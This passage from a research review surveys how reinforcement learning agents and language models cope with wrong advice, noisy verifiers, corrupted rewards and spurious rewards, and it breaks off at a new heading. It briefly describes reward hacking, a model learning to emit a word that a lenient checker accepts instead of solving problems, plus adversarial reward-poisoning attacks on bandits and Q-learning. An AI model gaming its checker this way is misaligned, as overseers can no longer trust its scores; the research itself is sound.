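*Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025) tested a much harsher kind of error, in which wrong advice recommended the action that the teacher considered worst. The agent had to find a goal on a grid. Every ten episodes, the goal moved to another of five places. The agent always followed the advice of a teacher trained for the current goal. Mesto and Cruz tested every combination of five advice frequencies and five accuracy levels, with 50 runs of each.

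| Advice frequency (L) | Advice accuracy (C) | Average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | – | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.23 | 85.0% |

In work by one of the 2018 study's researchers, an adviser who gave the worst possible recommendation 40 per cent of the time almost tripled an agent's success rate. The agent followed every recommendation, so its caution can't explain the improvement.

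The shape of the task probably explains why inaccurate advice still helps in some experiments. On an open grid, a right move takes the agent one step closer to the goal and a wrong move takes it one step away, so one cancels the other. If the agent follows advice on 60 per cent of its moves (L = 0.6) and the advice is right 60 per cent of the time (C = 0.6), it follows right advice on 36 per cent of its moves and wrong advice on 24 per cent, and drifts towards the goal. By this reasoning, advice breaks even at 50 per cent accuracy. Mesto and Cruz report a threshold of 0.6, but they tested no values between 0.4 and 0.6, so their results are compatible with 0.5. In the table-cleaning task, the break-even accuracy was near 80 per cent.

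The agent was also easy to help because it had little time to learn alone before the goal moved, while the teachers already knew the way. Mesto and Cruz say that their system "fails catastrophically" below the threshold, but in their figures it does about as badly as an agent with no adviser.

Reaching the goal earned 10 points and every other reward was negative, so a success rate of 85 per cent can't produce an average above 8.5. The reported average of 9.23 must come from a different set of episodes or contain an error.

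Mesto and Cruz also report that slightly wrong advice worked better than perfect advice. When they added random errors of about one grid cell to the teachers' estimate of the goal's position, the success rate rose from 66 to 77 per cent. With errors of about three cells, it fell to 41 per cent. They suggest that small errors make the agent explore more. However, the goals were so far apart that an error of one cell would almost never lead the agent to the wrong teacher, and the paper doesn't explain how else the error would change the advice of an already trained teacher. Without a clear mechanism, this is weak evidence that errors can be useful in themselves.

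*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) studied errors confined to part of a task. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door, put down the key and pick up a box in the next room, and it received a reward only at the end. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a program that could complete the task using eight separate skills. The researchers then replaced one or two of the skills with random actions and used the altered program to advise the agent.

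An unassisted agent earned almost no reward throughout training. When the program assisting the agent had one damaged skill, most agents reached a reward of about 0.9 within half a million steps. Damaging the program's ability to find the box did the most harm. The program alone then earned only about 0.2, but the agent it assisted eventually did about as well as the others. With two damaged skills, the slowest agent levelled off at about 0.6.

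These agents first learned how promising each situation was when something like the adviser was in control. They started with no preference among the actions, rather than copying the adviser's choices. At first they followed the adviser on a quarter of their moves, as in most of the 2018 tests, but this share fell to 2.5 per cent over the first fifth of training.

Kadkol and Wong also trained agents directly on the advised actions. Their reward started high, fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and one million steps, and recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 by two million in the tests with one damaged skill. The same errors therefore did more harm when agents copied the advice, though even these agents ended with a higher reward than the unassisted one. The two training methods also differed in other ways. For instance, the copying agents learned only from the adviser's successful episodes.

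*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) found, by contrast, that copying advice helped. Its agents received guidance from imperfect models that interpret images and text. When the researchers removed the step that trained the agents to imitate the advised actions, performance collapsed in all six environments, even when a rule-based teacher replaced the imperfect models. Carrying out good advice was not enough for these agents to learn from it. Each study compared agents with and without copying on its own tasks, and they got opposite results, so the value of copying probably depends on the rest of the training method.

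An agent can also receive advice as information instead of an instruction. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) added hints from a language model to the agent's observations, so the agent could learn when to ignore them. The hints were imperfect but sped up learning, most of all in the hardest of three environments.

*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) reports a similar tolerance in a language model trained on mathematics problems with hints. Deliberately misleading hints lowered its score on the AIME24 competition test by at most 3.9 points. The paper's explanation is that the model got no reward when a bad hint led to a wrong answer, and that the hints gradually disappeared during training.

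Advice from someone who admits uncertainty is much less dangerous than advice that is confidently wrong. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) let advisers rate the squares of a frozen lake with holes in it and accounted for how sure they were. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. The agent converts it into a probability of b + au, where a is the probability it would assume without advice. An adviser who knows nothing has u = 1 and leaves the agent's assumption unchanged. Such guidance substantially improved learning.

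### Comparing the experiments

The table includes the 2018 study and the Mountain Car experiment with stored advice for comparison.

| Study | Task | Kind of advice | Share wrong | Kind of error | How the agent used it | Compared with no adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and colleagues | Cleaning a table | Action | 20% | Unclear, often fatal | Obeyed at once | About the same |
| Bignold and colleagues | Mountain Car | Action, stored | 5% | Another action, repeated on every visit | Always obeyed | Better at first, then stuck |
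| Griffith and colleagues | Pac-Man, Frogger | Right/wrong labels | 20% | Random | Weighed against experience | Better |
| Yamagata and colleagues | Pac-Man | Right/wrong labels | 80% | Random | Estimated accuracy, reversed labels | Better |
| Frazier and Riedl | Minecraft | Action | 50% stated, about 38% actual | Random, harmless | Followed when unsure | Better |
| Mesto and Cruz | Grid with moving goal | Action | 40% | Worst action, reversible | Obeyed at once | Better |
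| Kadkol and Wong | Key, door and box | Action, from a program | One or two of eight skills | Random within those skills | Followed less and less often | Much better |

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they address different questions. The 2018 study measured how much of the benefit of advice remains when some of the advice is wrong, while Frazier and Riedl tested whether any benefit remains. Advice can lose most of its benefit and still help. Frazier and Riedl's agents did perform worse when the advice became inaccurate, as did Advise and the agents of Mesto and Cruz.

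Advice can also improve on an agent much more easily when the agent fails alone. The unassisted agents in the Minecraft, moving-goal and key-and-door tasks made little or no progress, so advice only had to be better than nearly aimless wandering. The table-cleaning robot did learn without advice, though slowly, and an adviser with a fixed error rate becomes less useful as the learner improves.

Experiments directly support some of the possible explanations. Griffith and colleagues gave four methods feedback of the same quality and got positive results with some and negative results with others, so the way an agent uses feedback matters. Yamagata and colleagues held everything else constant and showed that knowing the adviser's accuracy also matters.

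The effect of fatal mistakes has less direct support. It is consistent with the different results in the grid and the cleaning task, but those experiments also differ in their learning algorithms, how often the adviser intervened, and whether the goal moved. No study varied only the kind of wrong action, for example by replacing random wrong moves with the worst possible ones at the same error rate. None gave the table-cleaning robot a way to weigh advice against its own experience. Both missing experiments would take little compute in a task with only 53 states.

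Most of the favourable results also come from error rates of 20 per cent or more. They show that a learner can benefit from a poor adviser, but not how much it loses when a nearly perfect adviser starts making a few mistakes. Liang and Cruz tested a lower rate and found that their four-legged robot was sensitive to advice that was wrong 10 per cent of the time.

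## What can be proved about small fractions of wrong advice?

Theorems can settle some questions that the experiments leave open, because they rest on exact assumptions about the adviser's errors. If advice only affects which actions a Q-learning agent tries, wrong advice can slow the agent down but can't change the policy it finally learns. If the agent copies the advice, always obeys it or counts it as reward, a small share of errors can leave it with a worse policy however long it trains. But most of the results that show harm describe the worst case, in which the errors fall wherever they do the most damage.

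### Advice that only steers exploration

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* states the theorem for discounted tasks with a finite number of states and actions, under these conditions:

- the rewards stay within fixed limits;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- for each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares do not (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would do).

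The Q-values then converge, with probability 1, to the true values under the best policy.

To see why, suppose the worst entry in the table is off by D. Each update moves an entry towards r + γ max Q(s′, b). The reward r comes from the task, so only the second term can be wrong, and it is off by at most γD. Once the agent has updated every entry often enough, the worst error falls to about γD. With γ = 0.9, seven such rounds more than halve the error. Individual updates vary by chance because the same action can have different results, but the shrinking learning rate averages this out. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) gives the whole argument using only one outside result.

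This proof does not depend on the adviser, because advice changes which entry the agent updates next but not the value it updates towards. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) notes that the agent may visit states and actions in any order, provided it keeps visiting them all. An adviser who spoke on a quarter of the moves and was always wrong would not stop an exploring agent from eventually learning the best policy.

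The theorem also holds for any starting values. If an adviser misleads the agent for a thousand episodes and then leaves, the resulting table is just another set of starting values, although recovery may be slow if the learning rate has already shrunk.

The theorem puts no limit on how long any of this takes. Later work does, in terms of μ_min, the share of steps that the agent spends on its rarest combination of state and action. To get every Q-value within δ of the truth, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of steps needed is at most of the order of

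$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\delta^2}$$

when δ is small, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) adds that, in general, no analysis can improve on the dependence on 1/μ_min.

In the cleaning task, with seven actions and ε = 0.1, an unassisted agent tries each action other than the one it currently rates highest about once in 70 visits to a state. If the agent follows advice on a quarter of its moves, and the adviser never recommends one of those actions, it tries that action about once in 93 visits. If it follows advice on nine moves in ten, the rate falls to once in 700 visits, and the bound on training time is ten times that of the unassisted agent.

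However, this bound is a poor guide to whether advice helps, because perfect advice increases it in the same way and randomly wrong advice can reduce it. With L = 0.25, C = 0.8 and errors spread evenly over the six wrong actions, the agent tries each wrong action at least once in about 53 visits, more often than it would without advice. The bound covers the time needed to learn every Q-value, including those of actions that no sensible agent would take. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) points out that data from an expert can be more informative than its μ_min suggests.

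### Where the guarantee fails

An agent that always follows advice violates the condition that it keep trying every action. If the adviser speaks on every move and is always wrong in some state, the agent never tries the right action there, so μ_min is zero and no amount of training helps.

A perfect adviser breaks the same condition, because the agent acts perfectly while advised but learns nothing about the other actions. In the 2018 study, Q-values started as random numbers between 0 and 1, while the correct first move of a fifteen-move episode has a true value of about 0.15. After the adviser left, an untried action would almost always look better than the right one, even if it was fatal. The agent would then have to learn from the failures that the adviser had prevented.

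SARSA under permanent advice learns values that are right only while the adviser keeps interfering. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) proves that Q-learning and SARSA both converge when something overrides the agent's actions, but not necessarily to the same policy. Q-learning ignores the overrides, and whether SARSA does depends on how the programmer extends it to handle them. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a correction that makes SARSA update as if the agent had chosen the next action itself. With this correction, SARSA could learn the right values even if the adviser never stopped interfering.

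*Advice turned into reward* changes the task. Q-learning still converges, but to the best policy for the combined reward from the task and the adviser. Unless the adviser's reward is derived from a potential function, that policy may be to cycle through the same states.

### Copying an adviser's mistakes

In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions and receives no reward, so it cannot discover that an action was bad. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the performance lost to copying errors can grow with the square of the episode's length.

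Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the agent's choice differs from the expert's with probability e in the states that the expert visits. Over an episode of H steps, the agent's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

$$e\,H^2$$

The bound holds because the chance of leaving the expert's path during an episode is at most eH, and leaving it adds at most H to the episode's cost. With e = 0.01 and H = 100, the bound eH² is 100, the highest cost an episode can have, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this error rate.

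The bound is somewhat pessimistic for these numbers. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the squared term by imagining an agent that is completely lost after its first mistake, so that every step from then on costs 1. The exact expected cost for such an agent is easy to calculate:

| Error rate per step (e) | Cost if each mistake costs one step | Cost if the first mistake ruins the rest | Bound |
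|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 5% | 5 | 81 | 100 (the maximum) |

An error rate of 1 per cent can thus mean losing more than a third of the episode. At very low error rates, the loss is about half the bound, because the first mistake comes halfway through the episode on average.

The damage is much smaller if the agent can recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that some tasks really do produce quadratic losses, but also prove a milder bound. Suppose that one wrong action adds at most u to the cost of the episode if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The agent's extra cost is then at most

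$$u\,H\,e$$

where e is now the error rate in the states that the agent itself visits. To prove this, they imagine the agent acting first and then handing over to the expert, and they move the handover one step at a time. Moving the handover by one step changes the cost by at most u, and only if the agent and the expert disagree at that step. With u = 2, e = 0.01 and H = 100, the extra cost is at most 2.

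For advice, it matters whether e is measured in the expert's states or in the agent's own. An agent could copy an adviser almost perfectly on the usual route and still not know what to do elsewhere. Ross and colleagues therefore let the agent act, ask the expert what it should have done in the states it reached, and add the answers to the training data. This works when recovery is possible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, an agent that can question the expert does no better than one that only copies.

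These bounds also apply to an agent that obeys an adviser on every move, since the adviser's errors become the agent's errors. They don't apply to an agent that follows occasional advice and learns from its own rewards. A mistake can reduce that agent's reward just as much in the episode where it happens, but the agent can learn not to repeat it.

### False rewards

An agent that obeys a wrong recommendation still gets accurate data about the result. But if the agent counts evaluative feedback as reward, a wrong label falsifies the data. Researchers call this *corruption* and usually study it by letting an adversary decide which data to falsify.

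A small example shows why even unlimited training may not help. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Action B gives a reward of 1 either 52 per cent or 48 per cent of the time, and the agent has to find out which. An adversary who can falsify 2 per cent of the results can make B appear to give the reward 50 per cent of the time in both cases. The agent then sees the same data whether B is better or worse than A, so in at least one case its average reward per choice must be at least 0.01 below that of the better action.

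If random errors reverse the same 2 per cent of results, the agent can still find the better action. That action's 52 per cent chance then looks like 51.92 per cent, while A's still looks like 50 per cent. The difference shrinks by 4 per cent, so the agent needs about 9 per cent more trials to detect it. When an adversary places the same share of errors, the agent ends up with a permanently worse policy instead of learning slightly more slowly.

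Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, extended the argument to longer tasks. Their adversary sees everything and can change rewards and next states in a fraction q of the episodes. For any learning algorithm, there is a task with average rewards between 0 and 1 in which the algorithm, with probability at least 1/4, fails to get within

$$\frac{q}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

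of the best policy. The proof again uses two tasks that the adversary can make look alike. With q = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the unavoidable loss is 0.25. That sounds large, but the highest possible value in such a task is 10, so the loss is only 2.5 per cent of it. Longer tasks raise the loss and the available reward in the same proportion.

The guarantees for existing methods allow larger losses than the proven lower limit, which is proportional to q. Zhang and colleagues show that natural policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy directly instead of learning a table of values, gets within about √q of the best policy if the false rewards are bounded. A version that filters out suspicious data can cope with unbounded false rewards, but only gets within about q to the power of 1/4. These theorems don't establish that the first few errors are especially harmful. If losses grew with the square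 root of q, the first 1 per cent of false episodes would do as much harm as the next 3 per cent, but √q is only an upper limit, and the actual losses could be proportional to q.

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, limited the number of corrupted episodes instead of their share. They measure *regret*, the total reward an agent loses during training compared with always following the best policy. For k corrupted episodes, S states, A actions and T steps in total, the main part of their bound is

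$$(k+1)\,\sqrt{S\,A\,T}$$

multiplied by a power of the episode length and logarithmic factors. The algorithm does not need to know k. If k stays fixed, regret grows more slowly than training time, so the average loss per episode falls towards zero. If a constant share of episodes is corrupted, k grows with T and the bound soon exceeds all the reward there is to lose. The theorem thus covers an adviser who makes a limited number of mistakes, but not one who is wrong 5 per cent of the time forever.

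Lykouris and colleagues also point out that corruption in the first episodes can do irreversible damage to standard algorithms, which do most of their exploring then. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because an algorithm that explores less and less may stop trying the action it was misled about.

The strongest negative result concerns *bandit* problems, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among several actions and there is only one state. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who sees each choice and can alter the reward. Over T rounds, total changes of the order of log T are enough to make two standard algorithms choose an inferior action in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The algorithms are epsilon-greedy with exploration that fades over time, and UCB, which favours actions whose value is still uncertain.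 Increasing T from a million to a billion raises log T from about 14 to about 21, so a thousand times as many rounds require only about 50% more total change. For an agent that keeps exploring at a constant rate, the bound on the total change grows in proportion to T.

An adversary who falsifies a small fraction of rewards can also make the errors of ordinary Q-learning as large as they like, if the false rewards can be arbitrarily large. Maity and Mitra (2024) proved this in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*. Q-learning in effect averages the rewards it sees, so changing 1 per cent of them from 0 to 1,000 raises the average by 10.

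Right-or-wrong labels can do only limited damage of this kind. If the labels are +1 and −1, and at most 5 per cent of them are false for any action, the average reward shifts by at most 0.1 per step. With γ = 0.9, these shifts can change a Q-value by up to 1, which is still as much as the final reward in the cleaning task.

Maity and Mitra replaced the simple average with an estimate that extreme values can't distort. The remaining error is proportional to the corrupted fraction, and they show that an error of this size is inevitable. Their method updates all entries at once, which a real agent can't do. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) extends the result to an agent that learns from one step at a time, when each reward is false with a fixed probability below one half. Apart from the remaining error, learning is nearly as fast as with clean rewards.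 *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also allows the agent's observations of its state to be false. There is still a remaining error, which grows with the probability of corruption.

An agent that learns only from recorded data is worse off, because it can't go back and test a suspicious result. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that when the learner describes a task with d features, falsifying a fraction q of the data can cause an unavoidable loss of the order of dq, even if the adversary changes only the rewards. The loss grows with d because the adversary can concentrate the false data on one part of the task. The cleaning task has 371 combinations of state and action. If a data set covered them equally, falsifying about 0.3 per cent of it would be enough to replace everything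 the agent knew about one combination.

If the data don't cover the whole task, the agent also needs to know q. Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can adapt to an unknown level of corruption in this case. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) extends the positive results to more complex learners, but its guarantee also assumes that the total amount of corruption is known.

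### Good and bad teachers

*Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor, 2016) analyses action advice directly. The agent combines several teachers' recommendations by majority vote. In each round of training, it follows the majority's advice with some probability and otherwise follows its own policy, which it computes with an existing algorithm called REGAL.C. The probability of following the advice falls from round to round.

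Let ρ be the teacher's regret divided by that of REGAL.C, so that ρ = 0 for a perfect teacher and ρ > 1 for one who does worse than the unassisted learner. Let β be the lowest probability of following the teacher in any round. The theorem multiplies the regret bound for REGAL.C by

$$1-\beta+\rho\beta$$

The proof assumes that no mistake can permanently prevent the agent from reaching the parts of the task that matter. It splits the regret into the part that arises under the teacher and the part under the agent's own policy. With β = 0.2, a perfect teacher lowers the bound by 20 per cent, and a teacher with ρ = 3 raises it by 40 per cent.

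The theorem from Zhan and colleagues gives an upper limit on regret. A higher limit doesn't prove that the agent does worse, so the theorem doesn't fully support their summary that "good teachers help while bad teachers hurt". The limit also depends on the lowest β, which is close to zero if advice fades away. In their experiments, β started at 0.5 and halved about ten times, to about 0.001, so a perfect teacher would improve the limit by only about 0.1 per cent.

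The experiments support the slogan better. In three tasks, unassisted agents outperformed agents whose teachers recommended random actions or the worst ones. The bad advice slowed learning, but the agents given it still learned to behave optimally in the end.

Since ρ compares the teacher with the learner, even a good teacher has a ρ above 1 if the learner can do better alone.

### One wrong prediction

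An adviser could also tell the agent how much each action is worth. In *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, Golowich and Moitra (2021) gave the agent a predicted Q-value for every action in every state and studied how much this could reduce its regret. They found that the reduction depends heavily on which predictions are wrong.

The paper's example is a single state with 100 actions, of which one pays 1 on average and the others 0.995. If the adviser predicts 0.995 for all of them, 99 of the 100 predictions are exactly right, but they don't help the agent find the best action. No algorithm can do substantially better with these predictions than without any. If the one error is instead about a worse action, the regret bound can be about 100 times lower.

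An agent discovers that an action is overrated by trying it, but nothing prompts it to try an underrated one. If the agent simply trusted the predictions, a single error that underrated the best action could lead it to choose the second-best action forever.

Golowich and Moitra's main theorem therefore requires that the predictions never underrate the best action in any state. Let F be the set of misleading predictions, roughly those that make an inferior action look at least as good as the best one or overrate the best one. If each state has only one best action at each step, regret over T steps is at most of the order of

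$$\sqrt{H^5\,T\,|F|}$$

where |F| is the number of predictions in this set. Without predictions, the total number of states and actions takes the place of |F|.

Because of the square root, the bound rises steeply with the first few errors. When 1 per cent of predictions are misleading, the bound is already 10 per cent of what it would be if all of them were. This rises to 22 per cent when 5 per cent are misleading and 45 per cent when 20 per cent are. The bound is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that a little bad advice undoes much of the benefit, although the pattern resembles that claim. In long training runs a second bound also applies, which rises in proportion to the number of misleading predictions when they are all about equally hard to detect.

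To protect the agent against underrated actions, Golowich and Moitra make it explore before it relies on the predictions. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how much it explores. In the single-state version, the agent explores for a fraction λ of all steps. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 cuts the exploration part of the regret bound to a tenth when the predictions are good, but makes the bound for arbitrary predictions ten times as high. Even then, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so completely wrong predictions slow the agent down but don't limit what it can eventually achieve.

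In research on algorithms with predictions, *consistency* means good performance when the predictions are exact, and *robustness* means limited losses whatever the predictions are. An algorithm can have the best possible combination of both and still do badly when predictions are slightly wrong. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey, cites examples from one-way trading, where a trader must decide when to exchange money as the rate changes. The survey recommends specifying separately how performance should decline as errors increase.

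Partial trust is not always a good compromise. *Timely Information Updating for Mobile Devices Without and With ML Advice* (2025) analyses when a device should send updates. In one limiting case, the best worst-case performance comes from trusting the advice completely if its reliability passes a threshold and ignoring it otherwise.

### More advisers, same bias

Adding advisers reduces random errors but not errors they share. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, worked out how much each kind matters when the agent learns from comparisons instead of rewards. In each of K episodes, M sources compare the agent's attempt with one by a fixed reference policy and pick the one they prefer. Each source's probability of preferring the agent's attempt may differ from a perfect judge's, but the differences add up to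 at most ω over all K episodes.

Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where it is uncertain. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$$

and no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms in the worst case. More sources reduce the first term, because their random errors cancel out, but they leave ω unchanged.

An algorithm that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can do much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case where its regret is of the order of ω√K, up to a maximum of K. With 10,000 episodes, 100 sources and an average bias of one percentage point, ω is 100. The careful algorithm then has a regret of about 110 by this reckoning, while the naive one's can reach the order of 10,000, the maximum. The naive algorithm becomes too confident because it allows for random noise but not for bias, so it can rule out the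 truth and keep acting on a mistaken estimate for many episodes.

If the sources' bias never shrinks, for example if they stay one percentage point off on average, ω grows in proportion to K. In the worst case, the regret of any algorithm, including these two, also grows in proportion to K.

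## Are language models trained by reinforcement learning as sensitive to wrong feedback?

Language models tolerate random errors in feedback much better than the table-cleaning robot tolerated wrong advice. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, models trained on feedback that was wrong 20 per cent of the time or more still learned most of what they would have learned from perfect feedback. Consistent errors are more dangerous. If an automatic checker accepts every answer that contains a certain word, a model can learn to produce that word instead of solving the problem.

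### Two kinds of training

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the training algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second model called the *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as the reward. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program marks each answer, for instance by comparing it with an answer key or running code against tests. When no simple program can mark the answers, developers often use another language model as a judge.

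In the first kind of training, wrong guidance is a reversed preference, where the data label the worse answer as the better one. In the second, the checker can mark a right answer wrong (a *false negative*) or a wrong answer right (a *false positive*).

All of this is evaluative feedback, not action advice, so a wrong label can't force the model to make a fatal move. But the feedback is also the model's only reward, whereas the robot still got the correct reward from the task when its adviser was wrong.

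Most of the experiments with checkers use an algorithm called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares the reward r of each answer with those of the whole group:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *advantage* A more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

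### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out why random errors should mostly slow training down. Suppose a checker accepts right answers with probability TPR and wrong answers with probability FPR. On average, a right answer then earns

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

more than a wrong one. If J is positive, right answers become more common. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, the model unlearns what it knew. When errors are equally common for right and wrong answers, J is 2C − 1, so a checker that is 95 per cent accurate has a J of 0.9 and one that is 80 per cent accurate has a J of 0.6. In this theory, every positive J eventually leads to the same final accuracy, provided that the model sometimes finds the right answer by itself.

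Even a small rate of false negatives, where the checker rejects right answers, slows learning late in training. Once nearly all answers are right, a rare wrong one stands out in its group if the checker is perfect, and the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t² after t steps. If the checker rejects some right answers, the wrong one no longer stands out, and the share falls only in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then takes ten times as many steps instead of about three times as many.

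Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the scores in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. The model scored 20.8 with a perfect checker. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. False positives therefore did more harm, although false negatives cause the late slowdown in the theory. With scores this low, the model was far from the stage where that slowdown matters.

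Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on short Python problems. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the test results of every answer the model gave. When they did this for up to 20 per cent of questions, the average score stayed within one point of the 89.0 that the model reached with correct results. The loss was two points at 30 per cent and substantial from 40 per cent. Training runs differed enough that the true loss at 20 per cent could be almost three points, which is still small compared with the roughly 40 points the model gained from training.

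Reversing the feedback on single answers did more damage than reversing it for whole groups. With 10 per cent of single answers affected, the final score was about two points lower than with correct feedback, based on only two runs. The formula for the advantage suggests why. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right. If the checker rejects all eight, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If it rejects only one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.6 and the others get 0.4, so the algorithm pushes the model away from a correct answer. At an error rate of 10 per cent, at least one label in a group of eight is wrong 57 per cent of the time.

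The best-known evidence of robustness is *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), in which Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 5 per cent to a peak of 72.02 per cent, against 75.85 per cent with correct rewards. Training failed when they reversed half of the rewards.

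The rise from 5 to 72 per cent overstates how much the feedback helped. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, measured about 42 per cent for the same model before training, so much of the rise probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form. Lv and colleagues also rewarded the model just for using phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21 per cent, then fell because the model kept reconsidering its answers until it ran out of space. Checking the answers correctly therefore added less than six points to the peak, and the 40 per cent error rate removed nearly four of them.

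Wrong feedback did more harm in other models and settings. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30 per cent of the rewards. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending mostly on the model. That study used a fixed amount of training and penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, so errors that only slowed learning could still lower the final score.

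### Rewards that contain no information

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct, random and incorrect rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 before training was 49.4 per cent. It gained 29.1 points with correct rewards, 21.4 points when a coin toss decided each reward, and 24.1 points when only answers matching an incorrect key earned a reward. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and incorrect rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

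Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Shao and colleagues point to its tendency to write Python code while reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without it. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 to over 90 per cent. But this explains less than half of the gain. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, going from 65 to 90 per cent would have raised the overall score from 49 to 58 per cent, but the model trained with coin tosses reached about 71 per cent.

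It is still strange that random rewards strengthen one habit in particular. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much each update can change the probability of a word. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent in either direction. For a word with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be above 1, so it has no effect, but a rare word reaches its upper limit quickly. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to do.

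Other researchers dispute this explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given 60 per cent of each problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of MATH-500, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On problems it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that training with spurious rewards activates memorised answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured the untrained models under unfavourable conditions and so overstated the gains.

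Qwen's memory can't fully explain these gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave a version of OLMo-2 an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random text instead of the problem. They decided the rewards by coin toss. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. Neither the text nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the training can only have brought out an ability the model already had.

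This makes the untrained model a misleading baseline. If random rewards alone raise accuracy by 20 points, a similar gain with partly wrong feedback shows very little about the feedback, so random rewards would be a more informative baseline.

### Wrong answer keys

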